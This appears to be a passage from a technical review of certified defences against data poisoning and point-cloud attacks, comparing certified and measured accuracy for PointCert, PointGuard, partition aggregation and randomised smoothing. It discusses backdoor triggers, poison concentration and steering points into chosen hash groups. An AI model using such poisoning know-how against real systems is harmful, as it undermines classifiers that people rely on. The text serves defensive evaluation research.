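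Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many label changes it takes to flip each base classifier's vote, using a type of very wide neural network that allows exact or nearly exact answers. With few groups, each base classifier had plenty of training data, and many labels had to change to flip its vote. On CIFAR-10 with strong regularisation (a penalty that limits how closely a model fits its data), a vote among 10 base classifiers withstood 219 label changes for the median test image, while the ordinary certificate, which only counts votes, could certify at most 5. With 1,000 base classifiers, the vote withstood 173. The advantage over the ordinary certificate shrank as the number of groups grew, and it disappeared once a single label change could flip a base classifier's vote.

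PointCert's groups of 25 points are small too, which suggests that some of their votes may be easy to flip. The comparison is loose, though, because changing a training label and adding a point to an input affect a network in very different ways.

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested Deep Partition Aggregation on a version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 small training images in 1,000 classes. They put a black square on randomly chosen training images, relabelled them as one target class, and measured how often the trained defence assigned test images with the same square to that class. With 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 70.3% of test images against a single model, but on 22.5% against a vote among 16 models.

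The certificate for 16 groups covers at most 8 poisoned images. If the 32 images landed in random groups, they reached about 14 of the 16. If one image had been enough to change a base classifier's vote, the attack would have changed nearly every vote. Wang and Feizi point out that changing a base model may take more than one poisoned sample. But they chose the images at random and did not target particular groups, so the experiment shows only that votes were hard for an unsophisticated attacker to change.

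### Can an attacker choose the group?

An attacker who adds points to change a particular group's vote has to get those points into that group. Deleting points avoids this problem because the points are already in their groups.

In PointCert, an attacker can choose which group a new point falls into by changing the low-order digits of its coordinates. The group depends only on the remainder when the point's MD5 hash is divided by 400, so the attacker doesn't need to reverse MD5. If the coordinates have six decimals, changing the last two digits of each one gives a million variants of the point, all within 0.0001 of the original along each axis. About 2,500 of them fall into any given group, and shifts this small should barely affect the base classifier's scores.

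The attacker must know the hash function and control those digits. Someone who places a physical object in front of a LiDAR scanner cannot control the sixth decimal of each measurement, so the hash function would assign the new points to effectively random groups.

Wang and Feizi object to the idea that choosing a group is easy. Levine and Feizi had assigned training images to groups by the sum of their pixel values, and several later papers did the same. According to Wang and Feizi, this caused confusion, because researchers "improperly assumed" that attackers can easily target a chosen base model by manipulating the sum. They proposed a weighted sum instead:

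h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ (mod p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values, p is a large prime, and each weight is a random whole number from 0 to p − 1. For any two different images, the chance that random weights give them the same hash value is at most 1/p. Wang and Feizi used a prime just above 2⁴⁸ and two independent sets of weights, so the chance of any collision among their 1,281,167 images was about 10⁻¹⁷. They list "increased difficulty of manipulation" and faster sorting of the training data as benefits.

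For the plain sum, the assumption they criticise seems correct. Adding 1 to a single pixel value moves the image to the next group. With 250 groups, an attacker can reach any group in at most 125 such steps up or down, and can spread them over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

The weighted sum makes it harder to choose a group only if the attacker doesn't know the weights. The collision bound concerns images that happen to share a hash value, and it doesn't stop anyone from computing an image's group in advance. An attacker who knows the weights can make small changes to an image and recalculate its group until it falls in the one they want. With 16 groups, this takes about 16 tries on average.

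If the weights are secret, Wang and Feizi's objection is much stronger. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) describes a defence of this kind, in which the learner draws a random key that determines the hash function. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't compute which group an example will join. In principle, this could justify a somewhat larger guarantee, since some of the attacker's changes would land in the same group. That guarantee would hold only with high probability, and only while the key stayed secret.

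The sensitivity that lets an attacker choose a group is also why Zhou and colleagues object to dividing a cloud by the positions of its points. A small movement can send a point to a different group. This does little harm if an attacker can move only a few points, since each move affects at most two groups. But if the attacker can shift every point slightly, nearly all of PointCert's points change groups at once and the certificate offers no protection. Zhou and colleagues designed their own division, based on the frequencies that describe a shape, for attacks of that kind.

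PointCert's certificate holds whether or not attackers can choose groups, because the proof by Zhang and colleagues covers an attacker who picks the group of every new point. The same is true of Levine and Feizi's certificate for training sets. If choosing a group is hard in practice, the attacker is weaker than the proof assumes, so the certificate is still correct but more conservative than necessary.

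Measured accuracy depends on how much control the attacker has over the groups. Zhang and colleagues' addition attack has no step for steering a point into a chosen group, so it resembles an attack by someone who does not know the hash function. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence would add that step, and PointCert's accuracy against such an attacker could be lower than in the published curves.

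## What the gap between certified and measured accuracy means

Voting defences often keep far more accuracy under attack than their certificates guarantee. The certificate may be pessimistic, because it allows for a single change being enough to flip a group's vote, when in practice this may take several. Or the attack may have been weak, and a better choice of changes would have done much more damage.

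Both can be true at once. At any given number of changes, the gap is the sum of two parts:

empirical accuracy − certified accuracy = (worst-case accuracy − certified accuracy) + (empirical accuracy − worst-case accuracy)

The gap between certified and measured accuracy has two sources. The certificate may underestimate the defence's true robust accuracy, and a weak attack may overestimate it. An evaluation usually measures only the total gap, so a gap of 40 points could come entirely from the certificate, entirely from the attack, or from any mixture of the two.

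If a stronger attack lowers the measured accuracy by 15 points, the earlier attack was at least 15 points too weak. If the accuracy doesn't drop, the earlier attack may still have been too weak, because a better attack may exist.

Measuring how many changes it takes to flip one base classifier's vote directly tests the certificate's assumption that one change can be enough, but what the result shows depends on whether it comes from a proof or an attack. In the earlier "chair" example, the certificate covered 85 added points, so an attacker has to flip at least 86 votes. If someone proved that no group changes its vote after a single addition, flipping those votes would take at least 172 points, and the certificate would rise to 171. If an attack instead found 86 "chair" groups that each switch to "sofa" after three additions, 258 points would be enough to change the label. The proof would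 raise the lower bound on the defence's robustness and the successful attack would reduce the upper bound, but an attack that fails to flip a group's vote with one point changes neither bound.

The best evidence comes from computing the exact minimum number of changes needed to alter the vote, because this leaves no gap to explain. Researchers have come close to this for poisoned labels, but only with unusually simple classifiers.

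### Large and small triggers on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi's tests with black squares on training images show signs of both effects. They also tried more than the 32 poisoned images mentioned earlier, and two sizes of square, or trigger, on images of 64 by 64 pixels. One trigger was 16 by 16 pixels and the other was a single pixel. The table gives the attack's success rate against a single model and against a vote among 16.

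| Poisoned images | Average per group | Large trigger, single model | Large trigger, vote | One pixel, single model | One pixel, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 70.27% | 22.51% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 64 | 4 | 85.22% | 56.71% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| 128 | 8 | 95.04% | 83.50% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 384 | 24 | 98.27% | 97.25% | 0.52% | 0.20% |
| 1,281 | 80 | 99.49% | 99.00% | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 3,843 | 240 | 99.76% | 99.61% | 80.89% | 2.13% |

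The certificate's limit of 8 poisoned images for 16 groups applies only to images the attacker inserts. These tests altered existing images, and each alteration counts as two changes, so here the certificate covers at most 4 altered images.

With 1,281 poisoned images, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 67.36% of test images against the single model and on 0.35% against the vote. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The large trigger, with the same number of poisoned images, succeeded 99.00% of the time against the same kind of vote. An evaluator who ran only the one-pixel attack might conclude that the certificate was too low by a factor of more than a hundred. Most of that apparent gap came from the weakness of the attack, because the certificate must hold for every kind of poisoned image.

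The results with the large trigger are also some evidence that the certificate is pessimistic. Even with 64 poisoned images, an average of four per group, the attack failed on 43% of test images. As with 32 poisoned images, a single image with this trigger must often have left its group's vote unchanged, though a more carefully designed image might have changed it.

### Why splitting the data helps beyond the certificate

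Random placement gives each group about the same percentage of poisoned images as the whole training set. If an attack's success depended only on that percentage, every base classifier would be as vulnerable as the single model, and the vote would offer no extra protection once the poison had reached most groups.

Wang and Feizi attribute the protection to what they call poisoning overfitting, where an attack becomes less successful as the training set shrinks while the percentage of poisoned images stays the same. A base classifier with 80 poisoned images among 80,000 can memorise those 80 without learning the general rule that a black pixel means the target class. The trigger then has little effect on new images.

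Their one-pixel results fit this account. In every row of the next table, 0.1% of the training images carry the trigger.

| Groups | Poisoned images per group | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single model) | 1,281 | 67.36% |
| 3 | 427 | 15.45% |
| 4 | 320 | 4.48% |
| 7 | 183 | 1.91% |
| 9 | 142 | 0.96% |
| 16 | 80 | 0.35% |

The percentage of poisoned images seems to matter as well as the number. The attack's success rate was 0.52% against a single model trained on the full data set with 384 poisoned images, but 15.45% with three groups that each had about 427. The number of poisoned images is similar, but they make up a larger share of each group's data than of the full data set.

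The comparison also varies network width along with the amount of data. To save computation, Wang and Feizi narrowed the base classifiers' networks as the number of groups grew, from a width of 128 for the single model to 32 for 16 groups. The vote's accuracy on clean images fell from 52.53% to 18.29%, and a base classifier trained on a sixteenth of the data reached only 10.93%. Models that barely learn the real classes may also be slow to learn a one-pixel trigger, so some of the protection may be a side effect of poor learning.

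Wang and Feizi describe poisoning overfitting as an assumption about both the learning algorithm and the attack, and suggest that attackers could design poison that avoids it. The certificate doesn't depend on this assumption, but robustness that relies on poisoning overfitting could disappear when someone invents a better trigger.

### Poison aimed at a few groups

The attack also spread its poison evenly across all 16 groups, when it could have concentrated it in nine, a bare majority. With the large trigger, 64 images would put about seven in each of the nine groups. The random test with 128 images put about eight in each of the 16 groups and succeeded 83.50% of the time. As a rough estimate, then, concentrating the poison could do much better than 56.71%, though probably not better than 83.50%.

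With the one-pixel trigger, concentrating the poisoned images in nine groups would probably achieve little. It would raise the number in each of those groups from 80 to 142, and even 240 in every group gave a success rate of only 2.13%.

But an attacker may not need nine groups. Base classifiers that are right about 11% of the time and choose among 1,000 classes often scatter their votes, so a label could win with four or five votes. Concentrating 1,281 images on four groups would put about 320 in each, more than in any of the tests with 16 groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an attacker who chooses groups could achieve with either trigger.

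### Near-exact answers for poisoned labels

Mohgaonkar and colleagues could calculate how much an attacker must change to flip each vote because, with a suitable training loss, a very wide network's prediction reduces to a weighted count of the training labels. Each training image has a weight that depends on its relation to the test image, and a label's score is the sum of the weights of the images that carry it.

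If all the weights are positive, changing an image's label from the winner to a rival narrows the gap between them by twice the image's weight. The attack that needs the fewest changes therefore starts with the winner's most heavily weighted images. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 10 to 4 in two base classifiers. In the first, every image has a weight of 1, so "dog" needs four changed labels to overtake. In the second, a single "cat" image has a weight of 7, and changing its label is enough. A certificate that only counts votes treats these two classifiers alike.

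With more than two classes, it is NP-hard to find the fewest label changes that make a base classifier predict a particular class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated lower and upper limits on that number. For the lower limit, the class only has to overtake the current winner, even if a third class ends up ahead of both. The upper limit comes from an actual list of label changes that makes the classifier predict the class. They combined the lower limits across groups to get a certificate for the vote, and the upper limits to get an attack on it. The two gave nearly equal results in their main experiments.

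These results show that vote counting can greatly underestimate how many changed labels a defence withstands. With 12 groups on MNIST, vote counting can certify an image against at most 6 changed labels, but the calculation certified the median correctly classified test image against 356. The gap is most extreme with a single model trained on all the data, where vote counting certifies nothing because one changed label could change the only vote. The calculation certified some CIFAR-10 test images against as many as 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set.

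### Why the pessimism shrinks as groups multiply

Gosch and colleagues cite this work for the finding that vote-counting certificates are overly conservative with few groups and become nearly tight with many. A calculation with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels shows why this is plausible. Suppose an attacker always has to change 1% of a base classifier's labels to flip its vote, and has to flip half the votes.

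| Groups | Labels per group | Changes to turn one base classifier | Votes to turn | Changes to turn the whole vote | Most that vote counting can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 250 | 5 |
| 100 | 500 | 5 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| 500 | 100 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

As the number of groups grows, each vote takes fewer label changes to flip, but the attacker has to flip more votes, so the total number of changes needed stays at 250. The vote-counting limit rises until it reaches that total, when changing one label is enough to flip a base classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues observed much the same on CIFAR-10 for one of their two training losses. The median number of certified changes stayed roughly level until the two certificates met.

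The pattern depends on how stable the base classifiers are. With very weak regularisation, a few changed labels could change a base classifier's vote even when its group was large, so vote counting was only slightly pessimistic with few groups. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the number of groups alone whether a certificate is conservative.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, though the error shrinks as the width grows. The CIFAR-10 base classifiers were also very simple, with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, and they worked on features extracted by another network. For ordinary finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a looser method on a small number of groups, which still certified substantially more than vote counting. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) had already certified single wide networks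 exactly, but its method is practical only for training sets of up to a few hundred examples.

Gosch and colleagues suggest that a similar pattern could hold for graphs. Their defence divides the 7,981 edges of Cora-ML among 800 groups, about ten each. One hostile edge is therefore a large share of a group's data, so the group's vote seems likely to be easy to change. But each group then adds synthetic edges, up to 20 times as many as the original graph had. These could outweigh the hostile edge, or the hostile edge could distort how the network chooses them. Gosch and colleagues' transfer attack wasn't adaptive, so we can't tell from it which happens. They call for adaptive attacks to measure how tight such certificates are.

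### A 30-point margin in network-intrusion detection

A gap can also arise when the two figures measure different things. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses randomised smoothing to protect language models that label network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Each input describes one connection through features such as packet sizes and port numbers. The defence adds random noise to the features that an attacker controls and takes a vote over 200 noisy copies. The certificate covers changes to those features up to a limit on their total displacement.

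Li tested the defence with a transfer attack computed on XGBoost, a different type of classifier. Accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by about 17 to 32 percentage points on two data sets. Li takes this margin, given as "up to 30" points on one data set, as a sign that the statistical estimate from 200 copies is conservative. Li also warns that the two accuracies use different denominators and different limits on the attacker, and calls the experiment a consistency check.

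Much of the reported margin comes from the two measures having different denominators. Accuracy under attack is the share of initially correct classifications that stay correct under attack, while certified accuracy is a share of all connections. The certified figures match those for the language models Qwen3-8B on the CIC-IDS-2018 data and LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021. Without an attack, the smoothed versions of these models classified 79% and 88% of connections correctly, respectively. Multiplying accuracy under attack by these shares puts it on roughly the same basis as certified accuracy. In the first row of the next table, 91.4% becomes about 72%, and the margin falls from 24 points to about 5.

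The difference in limits has the opposite effect. The attack could move every controllable feature by up to ε, but the certified figures were for a total displacement of ε. Moving 14 features by 0.05 each gives a total displacement of 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. Li also reports certified accuracy at this larger displacement, and it is lower. For ε = 0.15, the attack can reach a displacement of 0.56 on one data set and 0.75 on the other. With 200 copies and the noise level used, the method can certify displacements only up to about 0.46, so certified accuracy against the full attack is zero.

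| Data set | ε | Reported accuracy under attack | Reported certified accuracy | Reported margin | Accuracy under attack, all connections | Certified accuracy, same limit | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 91.4% | 67.5% | 24 | about 72% | 55.0% | about 17 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 91.4% | 59.4% | 32 | about 72% | 0% | about 72 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 98.4% | 81.7% | 17 | about 87% | 65.0% | about 22 |
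| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 100.0% | 70.0% | 30 | about 88% | 0% | about 88 |

Sampling accounts for little of the reported margins. When Li used 1,000 noisy copies instead of 200, certified accuracy at a displacement of 0.05 rose by 1.2 points on average and by 4.1 at most. Adding copies matters more at large displacements because it raises the limit on what the method can certify. With 1,000 copies, that limit would be about 0.62, so the method could certify some connections in the second row but none in the fourth.

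The results also suggest that the attack was weak. Tripling ε only adds to an attacker's options, so the best possible attack can't become less successful. This attack's success rate stayed the same on CIC-IDS-2018 and fell from 1.6% to zero on HIKARI-2021. The drop may be chance, since the test sets were small, but the attack gained nothing from the larger ε. Even without smoothing, it fooled the models on at most about 19% of connections. The corrected margins are therefore probably due in good part to the weak attack, and they don't show that the certificate is conservative.

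### Statements that a wide gap supports

If a defence keeps 80% accuracy under a particular attack and has 30% certified accuracy for the same allowed changes, the certificate understates its worst-case accuracy by at most 50 points. A narrow gap would be far more informative, because it would show that both figures were close to the true worst-case accuracy.

The gap alone doesn't show that the certificate is conservative or that the defence is robust beyond its certified size. Showing either would require a lower limit on the effort needed to turn votes, such as the one Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated. The gap also doesn't show that the certificate is tight and the attack poor.

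Some of the gap may also be unavoidable. PointCert cannot certify any prediction beyond 200 added points, so past that limit the gap equals the accuracy under attack. It would be wide there even if one added point were enough to change each vote, as long as the attack failed to find those points.

An evaluator could directly measure part of PointCert's pessimism about deleted points by removing each point in every group, one at a time, and checking whether the group's vote changes. If no single deletion changed any group's vote in the "chair" example, the certificate would rise from 85 deletions to 171. If many groups changed their vote to "sofa" after one deletion, the original certificate would be close to the true limit.

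## Comparing defences on equal terms

A comparison shows that one defence is more robust than another if the first's certified accuracy is higher than the second's accuracy under attack, on the same test inputs and for the same permitted changes. Most published comparisons don't meet this condition, but the one between PointGuard and undefended PointNet does. With 30 modified points, PointGuard's certified accuracy is 69.7%, while PointNet's accuracy under attack is 0%.

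### Pairs of figures that leave the ranking open

Liu and colleagues also compared PointGuard with DUP-Net, which removes outlying points and refills the cloud. For DUP-Net's accuracy under a deletion attack, they used the figure reported in the DUP-Net paper.

| Deleted points | PointGuard, certified accuracy | DUP-Net, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
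| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

PointGuard's figures are lower limits and DUP-Net's are upper limits, so either defence could be the more robust one. Based on the table, DUP-Net is at most 2.7 points better with 50 deletions and 4.2 points better with 150. A better attack on DUP-Net could show that it is much less robust than PointGuard.

Liu and colleagues also found that undefended PointNet sometimes kept higher accuracy under deletion attacks than PointGuard could certify, and concluded that existing deletion attacks are too weak. That doesn't follow, because the comparison is between two different classifiers. The figures could be the same even if the attack had found the worst possible deletions for PointNet, provided PointGuard's certificate was conservative.

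Accuracy under attack is weak evidence for ranking defences unless each one faces attacks designed for it. Zhou and colleagues compared FreqCert, their frequency-based voting defence, with two defences that have no certificate. All three used the same networks and faced attacks with the same total displacement, 1.25. With PointNet, accuracy under PGD was 78.9% for FreqCert, 74.8% for DUP-Net and 74.1% for IF-Defense. But Sun and colleagues had already reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% with adaptive attacks that moved each coordinate by at most 0.01. In a cloud of 1,024 points, that is a total displacement of at most 0.55. If both studies scaled their clouds alike, the PGD attack that left DUP-Net with 74.8% accuracy was far from the strongest available. FreqCert's four-point lead could disappear or grow under attacks designed for each defence.

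If two defences are tested with attacks that don't suit them equally well, the comparison is more reliable when the winner faced the better-suited attack. This was the case when PointGuard beat PointCert under deletion. A better attack on the winner could still reverse the ranking.

Comparing the certified accuracies of two defences shows only how much robustness researchers have proved for each. With 50 perturbed points, Zhang and colleagues certified an accuracy of 79% for PointCert and 0% for both PointGuard and randomised smoothing. The zeros do not mean that an attacker can defeat those two defences on every point cloud. If an attack with 50 perturbed points reduced PointGuard's accuracy below 79%, that result and PointCert's certificate would together prove that PointCert is more robust than PointGuard at that size.

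### Matching defences by clean accuracy

Each of these defences has a setting that trades accuracy on unaltered clouds (clean accuracy) for robustness. The setting is the number of groups m in PointCert, the subset size k in PointGuard, and the noise level σ in smoothing. A defence could do better at large perturbation sizes just because its setting gives up more clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept PointCert at m = 400 and searched for the k and σ that gave the other two about the same clean accuracy, which were k = 256 and σ = 0.25.

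The method is reasonable, but it gives PointGuard subsets ten times as large as PointCert's groups, and subset size determines how much PointGuard can certify. The next table shows the two certificates for a cloud of 10,000 points when every vote goes to the correct label.

| Defence | Points behind each vote | Most modified points it can certify | Most added points it can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
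| PointCert, m = 400 | about 25 | 100 | 200 |
| PointGuard, k = 256 | 256 | 26 | 26 |
| PointGuard, k = 128 | 128 | 53 | 53 |
| PointGuard, k = 64 | 64 | about 107 | about 108 |
| PointGuard, k = 25 | 25 | about 270 | about 280 |

When each vote is based on 25 points, PointGuard's limits are higher than PointCert's. Modifying a point can affect two of PointCert's groups, while in PointGuard the new point replaces the old one in the same subsets. In PointCert's worst case, each changed point also falls in a different group, whereas several changed points often fall in the same random subset in PointGuard and spoil only one vote.

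Zhang and colleagues varied k and found that PointGuard with a very small k tolerated more changed points but had much lower clean accuracy than PointCert. They attributed the lower accuracy to PointGuard estimating vote shares by sampling.

The effect of sampling seems too small to explain a large loss. With 10,000 subsets and an error probability of 0.0001, PointGuard withholds a label only if the lead is below about 4 percentage points. PointCert's leads are usually much wider. To certify 50 perturbed points, it needs a lead of 200 votes out of 400, and it had one that large on 79% of test clouds with only about 25 points per group. If the same base classifier labelled random subsets of 25 points, it should produce similar leads.

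Another possible cause is a difference in training. PointCert's base classifier learns from all 400 groups of every training cloud, while Liu and colleagues train PointGuard's classifier on one random subset of each cloud in a batch. With the same number of passes over the data, PointGuard's classifier would see far fewer examples.

Liu and colleagues' own results show that PointGuard can work well with small subsets. Their 69.7% came from subsets of 16 points in clouds of 2,048. Sixteen random points look much the same whether they come from 2,048 points on an object's surface or from 10,000. If the vote shares were equal, PointGuard would certify the same clouds against about 146 modified points out of 10,000, more than PointCert's maximum of 100. This figure is calculated, not measured, and the base classifiers had different training sets, because Zhang and colleagues used only half of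 the ModelNet40 training clouds for theirs.

A direct test would be to run PointGuard with PointCert's trained base classifier and k = 25. The two defences would then differ only in how they form the groups and count the votes. Without that test, the result of 79% against 0% favours PointCert over PointGuard with k = 256, but it is weak evidence that disjoint groups are better than random subsets.

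*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares defences that raise an alert when an image may contain an adversarial patch. Some earlier defences were closely tied to particular base models, so the researchers rebuilt them in their own software and checked that the new versions performed about as well as the published ones. They lacked the computing power to do this for every defence, so they used published figures for the rest.

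The comparison also depends on the type of attack. If an attacker can only delete points, no new subsets appear, so the runner-up in PointGuard's vote gains nothing. The condition for a certificate is then q < p_y − p_e instead of 2q < p_y − p_e, where q is the share of subsets that contain a changed point. With k = 256, PointGuard can certify up to about 230 deletions, compared with PointCert's maximum of 200. At 50 deletions, PointGuard requires a lead of 73 percentage points and PointCert requires 25. PointCert probably still certifies more clouds at that size, but PointGuard's result can now be above zero.

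### Converting a smoothing radius into a number of points

Randomised smoothing's zero comes from the conversion of its certificate, a limit on total displacement, into a number of points.

The certified distance, or radius, is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the runner-up gets everything that the winner does not, the formula simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

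ModelNet40 objects fit inside a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The longest possible move in this cube is from one corner to the opposite one, a distance of η = 2√3, or about 3.46. If an attacker moves t points that far, the total displacement is η√t, because total displacement is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. A radius γ therefore covers

t = ⌊γ² / η²⌋

freely moved points. Certifying one point takes a radius of 3.46, and certifying 50 takes 24.5.

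The largest radius that smoothing can certify depends on the noise level σ and the number of samples N. If all N noisy copies receive the same label, the lower confidence limit for p_A is α^(1/N), where α is the error probability. With N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this limit is 0.99931, which corresponds to 3.20 standard deviations on a normal distribution. Multiplying by σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.80.

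Zhang and colleagues mention an error probability of 0.001 only as an illustration. They took their remaining settings from Liu and colleagues, whose defaults for PointGuard are 10,000 samples and an error probability of 0.0001. If smoothing used the same values, its largest radius was 0.78, which converts to (0.78/3.46)², or about 0.05 of a point, and rounds down to zero. Even with a perfect base classifier, smoothing would then have scored 0% at one modified point, let alone 50.

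More samples would not help. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) puts the number of samples needed to certify a radius of 4σ at about 100,000, and 4σ is only 1.0 here. A radius of 3.46 would need more than 10⁴⁴ samples. More noise would not help either, since σ would have to be about 1.1, which would scatter each point over a region larger than the object. Liu and colleagues compared PointGuard with smoothing at σ = 0.5, where 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most about 1.56, so smoothing was also bound to score 0% in their comparison.

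The conversion does not cause smoothing's result of zero. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the class probabilities alone cannot certify any change outside the radius. An attacker also does not need to move a point across the cube's full diagonal to exceed that radius, because every position in the cube is at least 1.73 from the farthest corner, more than twice the largest radius. The zero only confirms that smoothing protects against a different kind of change, such as a very slight shift of every point, which PointCert's certificate does not cover.

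The conversion also assumes that changed points stay inside the cube, but Zhang and colleagues' attacks don't limit coordinates, so a point can leave the cube and move farther than η. The converted certificate would therefore not be a lower bound on accuracy under those attacks, even if it were above zero.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted an image defence by Jia and colleagues that keeps a random selection of the input's elements and replaces the rest with a fixed value. Its certificate counts changed elements directly, so the comparison needs no conversion. Its certified accuracy against modified points was similar to PointGuard's and lower than PointCert's. This comparison is better evidence than the result for Gaussian smoothing, though the size of the random selection affects the result, just as k does for PointGuard.

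A smoothing baseline can be a poor match even when both certificates use the same measure. Zhou and colleagues compared FreqCert with smoothing by total displacement. With σ set to 0.5, smoothing certified nothing beyond a displacement of 0.02, while FreqCert reached about 0.12. At that noise level, certifying 0.02 requires the correct label on only 51.6% of noisy copies, so the base classifier evidently could not recognise objects through that much noise. With σ = 0.1, smoothing would certify a displacement of 0.12 for every cloud whose noisy copies get the correct label 88.5% of the time. A fair test would try several noise levels and train the base classifier on noisy clouds.

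### Sampling error, computing time and points per cloud

Zhang and colleagues stress that PointCert's guarantee is deterministic. They write that a probabilistic defence with an error probability of 0.001 gives an incorrect guarantee for 1 in 1,000 classifications on average, although this is strictly an upper bound on the average rate.

The distinction hardly affects a comparison of certified accuracies. At Liu and colleagues' error probability of 0.0001, the 2,468 test clouds of ModelNet40 would contain on average at most 0.25 wrong certificates, which changes certified accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The distinction matters more in deployment, where a system that classifies ten clouds per second could issue up to 86 wrong certificates a day. The operator could reduce that number by lowering the error probability to one in a trillion, which would only shrink the largest smoothing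 radius from 0.78 to 0.69.

The difference in computing time is larger. PointCert's 400 groups contain 10,000 points in total, while 10,000 PointGuard subsets of 256 points contain 2.56 million. Most of PointNet's computation is on individual points, so PointGuard needs very roughly 250 times as much computation as PointCert to certify a cloud.

The clouds also differ in size, so Zhang and colleagues' 50 points are 0.5% of a cloud, while Liu and colleagues' 30 points are 1.5%. PointCert could not certify against as many added points on the 1,024-point clouds that many papers use. With 25 points per group, such a cloud has only about 41 groups, so the limit drops from 200 added points to 20, although it stays at about 2% of the cloud. Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert still outperformed earlier defences when all used smaller clouds.

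Total displacement also depends on the number of points. If every point moves by 0.01, the total displacement is 0.32 in a cloud of 1,024 points and 1.0 in a cloud of 10,000. Zhou and colleagues first define robustness by a limit on how far each point moves, but in their theorems and attack they limit the total displacement instead. For 1,024 points, the same ε allows up to 32 times as much total displacement under the first definition.

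### A network that ignores the edges

For poisoned graphs, Gosch and colleagues compared PGNNCert with a network that ignores edges and is therefore immune to changes in them. Many evaluations lack such a comparison. PGNNCert had lower certified accuracy than the network on every data set. Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert with Li and colleagues' published code and data splits, and used only 60 groups because the code needed too much memory for more.

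This ranking can be conclusive without any attack, because a defence's worst-case accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy on unaltered data. If the edge-ignoring network is more accurate than a defence on unaltered data, it is also more robust to every attack on the edges.

The clean accuracies published in the two papers show how high this baseline can be. Gosch and colleagues measured the first two columns and Li and colleagues measured the third, using different splits and network designs.

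| Data set | Network that ignores edges | Undefended graph network | PGNNCert, node-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 68% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 67% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 85% |

On CiteSeer, even the undefended graph network was less accurate than the one without edges. On PubMed, PGNNCert is 12 points ahead in the published figures, contrary to the general result of the rerun, so figures from different splits are not a reliable basis for ranking the two.

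Gosch and colleagues tested only the node-centric version of PGNNCert, saying that the two versions perform similarly against changed edges. This puts PGNNCert at some disadvantage, because the node-centric version can put an edge's two directed copies in different groups, so one changed edge counts twice when the task is to label nodes. With 60 groups, the node-centric version can certify at most 15 changed edges, compared with 30 for the edge-centric version. The double count doesn't affect clean accuracy, and Li and colleagues found little difference between the versions on that measure.

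PGNNCert also covers attacks on node features, and the edge-ignoring network has no protection against those. But that network does seem to be immune to node insertion in Li and colleagues' node-labelling tests, because the inserted nodes are not among the labelled training nodes and the network learns only from the labelled nodes' features. It would therefore have been a useful baseline in their experiments with inserted nodes, which compared PGNNCert only with other certified defences.

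Every comparison should include a simple baseline, because a defence can gain certified robustness by discarding information, as PGNNCert does when it divides a graph's edges among many groups. Comparing two such defences does not show whether either has discarded too much. Gosch and colleagues omit the parts of their own certified-accuracy curves that fall below the baseline.

For point clouds, the simplest baseline is a classifier that always returns the most common label. No attack can change its answer, so with 40 categories its certified accuracy is at least 2.5%. Any certified accuracy below this low baseline is worthless.

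### What a fair report states

Unsuitable baselines are a known problem in the wider field. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites Arp and colleagues' list of ten recurring mistakes in tests of machine learning for security, which includes inappropriate baselines. Arp and colleagues found these mistakes widespread in papers at leading security venues.

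A report that compares voting defences should state:

- **The threat.** Which changes can the attacker make, how does the report measure their size, and where can new points go? The size should appear both as a number and as a share of the input.
- **The attack objective for each defence.** Did the attack maximise an average loss, target the vote itself, or come from another model?
- **The attack budget and the computing time.** This includes the attack's steps and restarts, along with each defence's number of votes, samples and training passes.
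- **The denominators.** Is each accuracy a share of all test inputs or only of those that the defence first labelled correctly, and how does the report count inputs that receive no label?
- **A trivial baseline.** It should be immune to the attack by design, and the evaluator should run it on the same data split as the defences.

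## What an attack can show about a certificate

If an attack changes the label within the certified size, the certificate is false, and the proof or the code contains an error. If an attack succeeds with a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover, the proof still holds, but it doesn't cover everything a real attacker can do. If an attack fails, we learn very little about whether the proof is correct.

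One successful attack within the certified size refutes a deterministic certificate. A probabilistic certificate such as PointGuard's allows for rare errors, so refuting it takes more successes than would be expected from its error probability.

Attacks within the certified size are also an easy way to test the code. Suppose a program rescales each cloud to fit a standard cube before it hashes the points. One added point far outside the object would then change every other point's coordinates and move nearly all of them into new groups. PointCert's theorem, though still true, would not apply to this program.

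### A chain of certified models

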